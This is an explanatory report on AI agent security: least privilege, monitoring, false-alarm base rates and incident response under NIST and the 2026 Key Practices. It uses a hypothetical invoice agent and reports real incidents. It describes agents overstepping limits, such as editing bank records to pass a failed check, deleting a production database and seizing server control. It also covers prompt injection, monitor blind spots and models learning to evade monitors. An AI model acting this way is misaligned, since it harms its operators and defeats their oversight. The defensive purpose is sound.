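Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even with conventional software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more access than they needed. Unused permissions usually cause no trouble, so organisations have little reason to remove them.

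Limiting a general-purpose agent to the access one task needs can also prevent it from doing the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A token limited to reading that one project would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user's next task for the assistant is to repair failing software, which requires write access.

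One approach is to set permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 invented office tasks in six departments, using a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions each task needed. Limits based on department removed 27.9% of unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%, though the measure also counts permissions the system removed by mistake.

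The small model withheld at least one permission the agent needed in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be correct. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld needed permissions in 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. An attacker who can alter the task description can make either model grant too much.

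Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more from a limited budget, within bounds its owner sets. More powerful permissions use more of the budget. The amount used also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of that combination it already holds. One such combination is access to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something or send data out. If the agent holds one of these, the factor is 1.5. If it holds two, the factor is 3, and the system refuses the third. The paper leaves open how well this would work in practice.

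The accounts payable agent has all three. It reads invoices from strangers, sees suppliers' bank details and prepares payments, so a company that adopted this rule would have to remove one of them. Taking away the agent's permission to edit supplier records wouldn't be enough, because it would still make changes when it prepared payments. That permission is still the best one to remove first, because the finance team would have only two bank changes a month to enter by hand. An agent that does one repetitive job is much easier to restrict than a general assistant.

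The official advice is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out paying suppliers. The NCSC says that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A cautious manufacturer could have the agent read invoices and flag discrepancies while a conventional program prepares payments from the supplier records.

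## Can monitoring detect an AI agent acting outside its task?

Monitoring can often catch an AI agent that contacts an unfamiliar website or opens files it has never needed. It is much less likely to detect the accounts payable agent changing the valve maker's bank number, because the agent uses its usual account and tools, and the edit looks like the two legitimate bank changes the agent makes each month.

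A more sensitive monitor would catch more wrong edits but also raise more false alarms. When real problems are rare, even a very accurate monitor can produce hundreds of false alarms for each real problem it catches, and someone has to check them all.

### What Detect covers

The CSF's Detect function has two categories. Continuous monitoring (DE.CM) covers watching networks, premises, staff, outside service providers, hardware and software. Adverse event analysis (DE.AE) covers what people do with the results, such as correlating records from several sources, estimating the damage and declaring an incident.

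An AI agent comes under DE.CM-09, which covers the monitoring of software, and also under DE.CM-06 if an outside company hosts it. A gap is more likely under DE.AE-08, where an organisation declares an incident when an event meets the criteria it has set. If the manufacturer's criteria mention only malware, stolen passwords and break-ins, its staff could see the agent's edit and have no reason to declare an incident.

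Conventional monitoring tools look mainly for attackers. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4* reproduces the SP 800-53 control on system monitoring, which lists intrusion detection, malicious code protection, scanning tools, and software that monitors audit records and network traffic. The control also suggests placing monitoring devices at selected points on the perimeter and near important servers. The invoice agent is already inside the perimeter and runs no malicious code, so of these tools, only software that monitors audit records has much chance of detecting the edit. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) similarly argues that the detection measures in existing incident response frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe.

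### How behaviour analytics scores an account

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is software that learns what each account normally does and flags departures from it. An "entity" can be a server or a software account, so a company can use UEBA on agents without buying a new kind of product. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends this, and warns that nobody would watch a separate monitoring system for agents.

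The software gathers log entries from several systems and matches them to accounts. For each account it counts things such as payments per day, systems used and data sent. From a few weeks of counts it works out an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from the average. These figures are the baseline. A simple score for a new day is then:

score = (today's count − average) / standard deviation

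Suppose the invoice agent prepares 50 payments a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A day with 74 payments scores (74 − 50) / 8 = 3. If the counts follow a bell curve, a score of 3 or more occurs by chance about one day in 740, so the company might set its alert at 3. Commercial products usually combine many such scores, give sensitive actions more weight and compare each account with similar ones.

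The $40,000 payment hardly affects the score, because it might raise the day's total only from 50 to 51, which scores about 0.1. Counting bank changes doesn't help much either. If the agent makes two a month on average, and they occur independently, there will be three or more by chance in about a third of months.

The order of events is more revealing. The invoice failed its check, the agent edited the supplier's record, and the invoice then passed. If finance staff always open a request before a legitimate bank change, a simple rule can flag any change made without one, and no baseline is needed. But SC Media points out that narrow rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones produce too many alerts about legitimate but unusual work. A rule about bank numbers, for example, wouldn't flag the agent changing a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 60.

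A broader rule could flag any agent that is refused or fails a check and then finds another way to the same result. The PocketOS agent did roughly this when its credentials didn't match, and so did OpenAI's agent when the Medicare site refused its requests. The rule would also flag many harmless retries, so a company would need to test it on old logs before relying on it.

### Why an agent's baseline is unstable

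A baseline is most useful when an account keeps doing the same job. The invoice agent nearly fits this description, since it always uses the same few tools and systems. A general-purpose assistant might summarise contracts on Monday and write database queries on Tuesday, so its use of a new system is very weak evidence that it is acting outside its task. The assistant may also work at any hour, so monitoring can't rely on activity at unusual times, which is one of the more useful signs that somebody has stolen a person's password.

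An AI agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice, according to earlier NIST work quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4).

High volume makes false alarms a bigger problem. If an invoice agent processes about 50 invoices a day and takes 20 recorded actions on each, it takes about 1,000 actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 would raise about one false alarm a day for that agent. A company with 40 such agents would get about 40 a day.

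Updates can also make a baseline obsolete immediately. A new model version, or a new sentence in the standing instructions, might change the number of tool calls per invoice from six to four. If the software needs 30 days to learn a baseline and the model changes every 60, the company has no reliable baseline half the time. And if a new version edits supplier records wrongly from its first day, the software will learn to treat those edits as normal. Participants in the workshops that informed AI 800-4 named "rapid releases from vendors" as an obstacle to monitoring.

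The manufacturer could reduce the problem by keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model version and standing instructions. When it reruns its 300 staged invoices after a change, it could also run a few hundred ordinary ones and build a provisional baseline from those before the agent handles real payments. Comparing the agent with similar agents would help less, because copies of the same model may all start making the same mistake on the same day.

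### The base-rate problem

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations provides numbers for a worked example. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents, spread over six runs, among the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- False alarms: 141,000 × 0.01 = 1,410
- Real cases flagged: 6 × 0.99 ≈ 6

The detector is right about 99% of the time, but harmless runs outnumber bad ones by 23,500 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless runs means that only about one alarm in 240 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, someone spends about 350 hours finding six bad runs.

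The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, or how common bad runs are. The table applies the same hypothetical detector to 141,006 runs in each case.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 141,006, as in Anthropic's review | 6 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 1,409 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,396 | 1,396 | 50% |
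| 10 in 122, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | 11,442 | 1,294 | 90% |

Neither laboratory rate is a good guide to business use. Anthropic told its models to attack something, ran them without the usual safeguards and counted only successful break-ins. An invoice agent has no instruction to attack, so it would probably break into other companies far less often. But it might wrongly edit supplier records far more often than once in 23,500 invoices, and Anthropic did not look for such edits in its review.

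In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had left out some runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to four incidents across seven runs. Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in its models, but it now attributes them partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

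The manufacturer can estimate its workload without knowing its true base rate, because the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the number of harmless events. With about 1,000 payments a month, a 1% false alarm rate means about ten false alarms a month, which one person can handle. If the manufacturer monitors only bank changes, it can check both by hand without a detector.

Security staff can miss real alerts when there are too many false ones. The US agency CISA recently tested two organisations with red teams, which have permission to imitate attackers. Security Magazine reports that security staff at the first organisation didn't detect the red team as it entered several workstations, gained greater privileges and moved to other systems. According to the security vendor Datapath, that organisation's tools had raised alerts, but thousands of false positives and routine alerts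 obscured them. Staff at the second organisation isolated the compromised workstations within minutes.

A better detector wouldn't have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, because its staff looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue.

### What a second check changes

A second check examines only what the first one flagged. If it is as accurate as the hypothetical detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, it wrongly confirms 1% of the 1,410 false alarms, or about 14, and keeps nearly all six real cases. Someone can then investigate the remaining 20 or so alarms in an afternoon, and about three in ten of them will be real.

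But two AI models reading the same record may well make the same mistakes. In the study of models that judge other models' answers, leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the two checks' false alarms were correlated to the same degree, about 800 would remain:

141,000 × (0.01² + 0.56 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 796

The 0.56 comes from a different task, so the result is only a rough illustration of how much the benefit depends on the second check being independent. It is better to give the second check different evidence. For example, if the first uses the agent's own record, the second could use the firewall's log to see whether any data left the company.

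In September, Anthropic ran a much larger search in two stages. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done the second stage, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at one minute per transcript. Still, finding four known incidents again is little evidence of whether both stages missed others, and Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it was reviewing. According to National Law Review, the October 2026 Key Practices recommend having humans verify an incident's key facts and models from a different family cross-check them.

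An alarm also has to arrive in time. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so live monitoring could have given staff hours to step in. The company later tested its monitors on the behaviour in these incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught it reliably. The classifiers in its coding agent's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another set, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These results are useful but somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

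The PocketOS agent deleted the production database within nine seconds, too quickly for a person to respond to an alert, so only an automatic block could have stopped it. People have more time to respond in accounts payable. If the agent edits a record in the morning and a colleague releases the payment in the afternoon, an alert at lunchtime is early enough to stop the payment.

### What the October 2026 Key Practices recommend

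Two of the ten Key Practices deal with detection, including Practice 3, which covers monitoring for unexpected activity. Operators should first define each agent's security boundary and scope of action, because they can't recognise an action as outside the task unless the task is written down. They should then monitor four layers: the model, its harness (the surrounding software that runs its tools), the host machine and the network. This monitoring includes the agent's steps, outputs and reasoning, though developers report that a model's stated reasoning is an incomplete guide to why it acted.

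Practice 3 also recommends canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task requires. The manufacturer could add an invented supplier to its records and raise an alarm if the agent ever edits it. Legitimate work should almost never touch the decoy, so a canary avoids most of the false alarms that a general detector produces. However, a canary only catches an agent that strays outside its task, so it would not help with the valve maker's record, which is real and which the agent is supposed to use.

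The agencies want operators to prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring and logs. For the manufacturer, that means sending each log entry straight to a separate system where the agent's account has no permissions. This is a reasonable precaution even for an agent that has never misbehaved. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server and could have tampered with any log kept only on that server.

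Someone also has to notice if the logs stop. CISA's logging guidance covers whether an organisation can detect degraded logging, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The Key Practices recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For an invoice agent, the simplest policy is to stop preparing payments whenever the log is unavailable. This might delay payments to suppliers by a few hours, which is usually tolerable.

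Under Practice 4, operators should have both people and AI systems attack the monitors in tests, and should treat the agent output that monitors read as potentially hostile. A mid-sized company could run a smaller test once a quarter, in which someone stages a change to bank details that nobody requested and times how long it takes for anyone to call about it.

### The missing identity layer

The four layers suit a laboratory that runs its own models, but most companies rent their agents. The chief operating officer of Mitiga objects in TechRadar that Practice 3.2 omits the identity layer, through which a deployed agent acts. This layer includes accounts, access tokens and OAuth grants (permissions for one program to act in another).

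The table shows why this matters to the manufacturer if a vendor hosts its invoice agent. Contracts vary, so the last column describes a typical arrangement.

| Layer | What it could show about the $40,000 payment | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the invoice contained a planted instruction | Vendor |
| Harness | The failed check, the edit and the second check, in order | Vendor |
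| Host | Probably nothing unusual | Vendor |
| Network | Connections to the usual systems only | Partly each |
| Identity | The agent's account changed the bank number, and when | Manufacturer |

The records of the model and harness are the most informative, but the vendor holds them and may have reasons to share them slowly or selectively. The manufacturer controls the logs of its identity provider and accounting system, and those systems write the entries, not the agent or its vendor. An executive at Mitiga recommends using these logs to build a baseline of each agent's normal activity.

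He is right about customers, though Mitiga sells security services and benefits from the argument. The omission is more understandable in a document mainly for laboratories, which hold all four kinds of record themselves. It is also only partial, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the Key Practices refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. However, protecting a token from theft doesn't reveal what its rightful holder does with it.

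Identity logs are also limited because they record what an account did but not why. If the agent works under an employee's login, the logs may not even show that an agent was involved. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop gave priority to telemetry from an AI system's reasoning layer, to capture activity that conventional monitoring may miss.

A company can use its own identity logs to notice a suspicious change, but it needs the vendor's records to explain the change. Its contract with the vendor should therefore specify which prompts and tool calls the company can see, and how soon after requesting them.

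NIST is working on parts of this problem. In slides for a working session in May, NIST (2026) described a project to link an agent's actions to an identity and make those actions visible in logs. MeriTalk reports that NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to cover records from AI models.

### Obstacles listed in NIST AI 800-4

AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) collects the problems that organisations face when they monitor AI systems already in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops from 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is a good catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is, and the workshops took place a year before the incidents of 2026.

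One of the most serious obstacles to evaluating a monitor is the lack of reliable information about which actions were wrong. The manufacturer may learn that a payment was wrong only when the valve maker complains weeks later, and until then its records show a successful payment. If some errors go undiscovered, the company can't work out what share of all errors its monitor catches. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is hard to test for the same reason. Testing the monitor on staged errors helps, but only shows how well it catches the kinds of error that somebody thought to stage.

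Workshop participants also wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone acts. One said it was unclear what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly. For the invoice agent, the company can decide this in advance. It could automatically hold the payment after an edit without a request, but might only email the finance manager about an unusually busy day.

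An agent that works across many systems leaves fragmented logs, and identifiers for agents aren't yet standard, so following one agent from the mailbox to the accounting system can be difficult. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. A vendor's privacy commitments to its other customers may also prevent it from sharing records that would explain a failure.

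Monitoring also costs money, particularly when agents work on long tasks or people have to review the results. Qualified staff are hard to find. Participants added that a general tool is hard to build because the right measurements differ from one use to another. For example, a monitor trained to spot odd invoices would be little help with a coding agent.

Rao and colleagues also report a concern about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get rather than where the problem is likely to be. In accounts payable, it is easy to count how many payments the agent prepares each day. It would be more useful to check whether a new bank account belongs to the valve maker, but that information isn't in any of the company's logs, so someone has to phone and ask.

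## Can an organisation contain an AI agent and recover from its actions?

An organisation can usually stop an AI agent within minutes by withdrawing its permissions, if it knows what they all are. Recovering from the agent's actions is harder. A backup can restore the valve maker's old bank number, but it can't bring back the $40,000 or make the agent less likely to edit the next record that obstructs its task.

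### The SP 800-61r3 response cycle

NIST's current incident response guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two.

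Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 version spreads the work across the six CSF functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are for preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Staff feed lessons into an improvement category (ID.IM) as they learn them, even during an incident. Nelson and colleagues rate every outcome under Respond and Recover as high priority. They leave out detailed procedures, which they say change too often for a fixed document.

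The version of the $40,000 payment in which no one instructed the agent is a good test of this cycle. Suppose the agent changes the bank number on a Friday and a colleague releases the payment that afternoon. The valve maker phones the following Thursday morning to ask where its money is. By then the agent has prepared about 150 more payments.

### Triage

Under RS.MA-02, staff first check whether a cybersecurity incident has happened. NIST uses a legal definition, under which an incident either jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

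The first half fits an intruder better than the agent, which had permission to edit the record. The second half fits only if the company has a suitable policy, such as a written rule requiring the agent to set aside invoices that fail the check. Without one, the security team could reasonably treat the call as a bookkeeping error and send it back to finance, and nobody would look at the other 150 payments.

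Staff then decide how urgent the incident is. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected systems, the damage so far, the chances of recovery and what is known about the attacker. In this case there is no attacker to assess, so it would be more useful to ask whether the agent is still running and how many other agents share its model or instructions.

Nelson and colleagues give data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service as examples of incident types, but none of them fits a misbehaving AI agent. Craig Porter, an analyst at Gartner, says in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that organisations lack a shared definition of an AI incident. He expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behaviour rather than from attacks. His forecast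 combines careless staff with misbehaving agents, but it suggests that a list of attack types will leave responders without a category for much of what they see.

Responders sometimes let an intruder carry on for a while so they can learn more. They have much less reason to do this with an agent that nobody is directing, because stopping it doesn't alert an attacker and the company can study a copy later.

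### Containment

Containment (RS.MI-01) means stopping an incident from spreading. The examples in SP 800-61r3 include quarantining malware, moving an infected computer to an isolated network and halting an infected container, which is a packaged program running separately from others. These measures rely on the trouble being in one place. If a vendor hosts the invoice agent, the manufacturer has no machine to isolate. If the manufacturer hosts it, isolating the server won't stop a second agent or scheduled job that the invoice agent started elsewhere.

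Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also noted that isolating a single host may not be enough, because an agent can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. The workshop report lists "authorization-scoped containment" among the areas that need more work. To contain an agent this way, responders would review its permissions and decide which to withdraw.

For the invoice agent, the choices might look like this:

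| Action | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to edit supplier records | Further wrong edits | Staff enter about two bank changes a month by hand |
| Hold payments to recently changed bank accounts | Wrong payments already waiting for release | A few phone calls to suppliers |
| Suspend the agent's accounting account | All payments by this agent | Staff prepare about 50 payments a day by hand |
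| Pause every agent that uses the same model | The same fault in other departments | Several teams lose their agents at once |

The first two steps take a few minutes and cost almost nothing, so the finance team should do both immediately. It also makes sense to suspend the account until someone has checked the 150 later payments. Pausing every similar agent is a harder decision. In his slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) recommends preparing a containment decision tree in advance that sets out what the company can isolate without breaking production and what could happen if it does nothing.

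Responders also need to check that a withdrawn permission no longer works. Mitiga's chief operating officer warns in TechRadar that stopping an agent's process isn't enough if its tokens remain valid. He recommends revoking its grants, replacing its secrets and searching for anything it left behind, such as new connected apps, published packages or notes for other agents.

Key Practice 6 in the October 2026 guidance covers containment and recovery for AI laboratories. According to National Law Review, it calls for shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. The operator should then revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any route by which the agent could continue or return, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold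 faster than people can react, which is a good reason to make the shutdown automatic.

Someone also needs the authority to suspend the agent. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, includes a sample table of roles in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and lawyers are consulted. The manufacturer may have no AI engineer, but it can name a person who may suspend the agent without first finding the finance manager.

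CoSAI also suggests rolling back to an earlier model. This helps only if the earlier model didn't have the fault, and a company that rents its agent can roll back only if the vendor still offers that version.

### Evidence

The manufacturer should suspend the agent's accounts rather than delete them, and ask the vendor to preserve its records before anyone changes the agent's settings. The CSF outcomes on evidence are RS.AN-06, which covers recording what investigators do, and RS.AN-07, which covers collecting incident data and preserving its integrity. Neither specifies what to collect from an AI system.

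Key Practice 5 is more specific. It tells operators to preserve, as far as an investigation needs them:

- the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training;
- the environment the agent ran in, with its network logs;
- tamper-resistant, time-stamped records of its steps, tool calls and reasoning;
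- actions and tool calls that the system rejected.

Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they change nothing. Suppose the agent first tried to edit the purchase order, was refused, and then edited the supplier's record. A log of completed actions would show only the odd edit to the supplier's record, and would omit the refusal, which shows that the agent had looked for another way around the check.

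A manufacturer can't preserve the weights of a model it rents. The closest it can come is to record the exact model version and get the vendor to keep that version available until the investigation ends. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include evidence commitments, audit rights and incident notification clauses. The manufacturer has far more power to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract than after an incident.

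Workshop participants said that preserving prompts and outputs for investigators can conflict with protecting the private information in them. National Law Review advises companies, before an incident, to reconcile the practices with their retention schedules and privacy duties. It also notes that the agencies' document doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that expects a lawsuit might therefore be reluctant to write a frank report.

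### Root cause

To find the root cause of a fault in conventional software (RS.AN-03), an engineer can often feed the same input to the same version and watch the fault recur. An AI agent given the same invoice again might handle it correctly, which doesn't prove much.

Suppose the agent edits the record once in every 20 times it meets such an invoice. There is about a 60% chance that ten replays would show no edit (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The company would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the edit at least once. It would also have to run them on a copy of the accounting system, because replays on the live system might cause the incident again.

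Replays become more informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. If the agent edits the record in 10 of 200 replays with the month-end order in its instructions, and in none of 200 without it, the order is very probably part of the cause. The investigator still wouldn't know why the model responds to deadlines this way, and its developer might not know either.

The company can prevent a repeat without answering that question, by removing the agent's permission to edit the record that was supposed to catch a wrong invoice. Nelson and colleagues advise looking for "underlying or systemic root causes", and that permission is clearly one of them.

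The investigation also has to cover other agents. Under RS.AN-08, responders estimate an incident's size by looking for signs of it on other likely targets as well as the known one. National Law Review reports that Key Practice 5 extends this to similar agents, which the operator should investigate for involvement or the same control failure. The manufacturer could search its logs for any agent that failed a check, changed a record and then passed. It should run the same search on the invoice agent's earlier logs, since the valve maker's record may not have been the first one it changed.

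### Restoration and restart

Under RC.RP-02, responders choose precise recovery actions. Restoring the whole accounting database to its state on the Thursday before the edit would correct the bank number but erase a week of legitimate entries, so it is better to correct the one record by hand. RC.RP-03 calls for checking backups before use, which matters here because any earlier wrong edit by the agent would also be in the backup. The original contracts are a safer reference for bank numbers.

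Restoring from a backup can't reverse the payment. The money went to a business that the valve maker has since sold, so the finance team has to ask its bank and that business to return it. Backups also can't undo many other agent actions, such as emailing a customer or sending the police a false tip.

The agent itself is also hard to restore. Reinstalling an infected computer from a clean copy removes the malware, but reinstalling the agent brings back the same model, with the same tendency to act harmfully. CoSAI recommends recreating or retraining a model from trusted baselines, then testing it before it returns to use. That works best when somebody has tampered with the model or its data. If the fault was in the model from the start, the trusted baseline has it too. Only a company with access to the weights can retrain the model.

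Key Practice 7 therefore focuses on the controls around the agent. Operators should rebuild from verified versions of the model, software and tool settings, and fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

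This kind of replay is more reliable than the one used to find the cause, because the investigator can send the recorded actions directly to the controls without needing the agent to misbehave again. At the manufacturer, someone would send the same edit to a test copy of the accounting system and check whether the controls refused it and raised an alert. Because the result doesn't depend on what the model does, one successful test is good evidence that the controls would stop the same sequence of actions, but weaker evidence that they would stop a different one.

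Someone then has to decide whether to restart the agent, and record the decision and the remaining risk. That risk is probably small enough to accept if the manufacturer has removed the agent's permission to edit supplier records. If the manufacturer has only added an instruction not to edit them, it should keep the agent switched off.

### Recovery that does not train in the fault

Key Practice 7 also includes "training-safe recovery", for incidents that happen while a developer is training a model. The recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

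Both can happen by accident. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might get a high score by breaking out of its test environment and finding the answer elsewhere. If the developer repairs the environment but continues training from the latest checkpoint, the model may already have learned that breaking out earns a high score. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the incident avoids this.

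Detection can get worse if the developer penalises the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The model might stop breaking out, or it might learn to break out in ways the monitor misses. Alarms fall in either case, so the developer can't tell from them which has happened.

CoSAI recommends using material from incidents in later training, but this could also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. A developer can follow the recommendation and guard against this risk by keeping some monitors out of training altogether and using them only to check the trained model.

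A company that doesn't train models has a smaller version of this problem. If the agent's saved notes include "valve maker: invoice cleared after updating bank details", the agent may treat updating bank details as the approved way to clear an invoice next month. The company needs to correct the notes as well as the supplier's record.

### Notification

Nelson and colleagues divide communication about an incident into four activities: coordinating with those who help to respond, formally notifying those affected, informing the public, and sharing threat information with other organisations. The manufacturer has to tell the valve maker what happened, and it should tell the agent's vendor, which may have other customers with the same problem. Whether it must tell a regulator depends on its sector and location. RS.CO-03 also recommends notifying human resources of malicious insider activity,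 but that would serve no purpose here unless the investigation finds that a clerk acted dishonestly.

Key Practices 8, 9 and 10 cover the same subject for operators of highly capable agents. Under Practice 8, operators notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if it only passed through them on the way to its target. They also share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. Victims of an ordinary attack can't expect such records from the attacker.

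Practice 9 covers reporting to government. Operators first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not just on which systems it compromised. Practice 10 is to tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible" (quoted in The Vanguard USA).

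Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formal notification of a designated authority. Most of what is new in Practice 9 is voluntary sharing. A laboratory that takes part can learn from others' near-misses, but its disclosures can also expose trade secrets or help someone sue it. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach.

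### NIST's plan to revise SP 800-61

NIST has concluded that its guidance needs work. NIST IR 8621, its report on the workshop of 14 May 2026, draws on input from more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. According to MeriTalk, the report states that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants raised the difficulties with containment and evidence, and also wanted common formats for documenting incidents, clear responsibilities across vendors, and exercises for staff in handling a failed agent.

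The main proposal is the two-part update of SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans a community of interest to keep collecting lessons, and may revise SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information.

The thinking behind the two parts appears in *AI Incident Management*, workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026). The slides separate incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which it is the subject, meaning that its use or failure causes the harm. They list prompt injection as an example of an attack, so the invoice with hidden text would belong in Part A. Part B would cover the dishonest clerk as misuse and the uninstructed edit as malfunction, since the slides' examples of malfunction include specification gaming.

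This division is sensible for writing guidance, but responders who don't yet know the cause won't know which part to open, so the first steps would have to be the same in both.

Part B might also be narrower than it sounds. Raunak and Cihon describe its scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety", and a misdirected $40,000 harms neither. Their working definition requires harm to have occurred, so it would exclude near-misses. These were early proposals, and NIST says the scope will change with feedback. But if Part B keeps to them, ordinary companies will have little advice on agents that go wrong on their own, though they will have detailed advice on agents that criminals hijack.

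They may also have to wait. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines, and nearly 13 years passed between the last two versions of SP 800-61.

### Proposals from Japan and RAND

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable and extends SP 800-61r3 with two measures. Observability is how far an organisation can follow an AI system's decisions, internal state and data flows. Controllability is how far it can limit the effects of the system's behaviour. Combining these measures gives four situations, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

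| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: staff see the edit and block only edits | Limited control: staff see the edit but can't stop the next one |
| **Unobservable** | Limited observation: staff can't tell what went wrong, so they switch everything off | Unmanaged: staff learn of the loss from the supplier and can't stop the agent |

The limited observation case is the most useful part of this scheme. A company that can stop its agents but can't understand them will tend to stop too many, and the institute is particularly concerned about excessive system-wide suspension. An expensive shutdown over a minor fault may also make managers slower to approve the next one. Detailed logs therefore help contain an incident as well as explain it.

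Other parts are less convincing. The institute describes AI as updating itself during operation, but the model inside a typical business agent stays fixed until its developer releases a new version. Between releases, the changes are mostly to the agent's instructions, notes and documents, and a company can keep copies of all three. The institute also envisages an AI "incident judge" that would infer causes and decide how to limit the damage. The judge could be fast, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent if both used the same kind of model. The book is a conceptual framework, and the institute expects implementation guides to follow.

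Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) considered much larger failures in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

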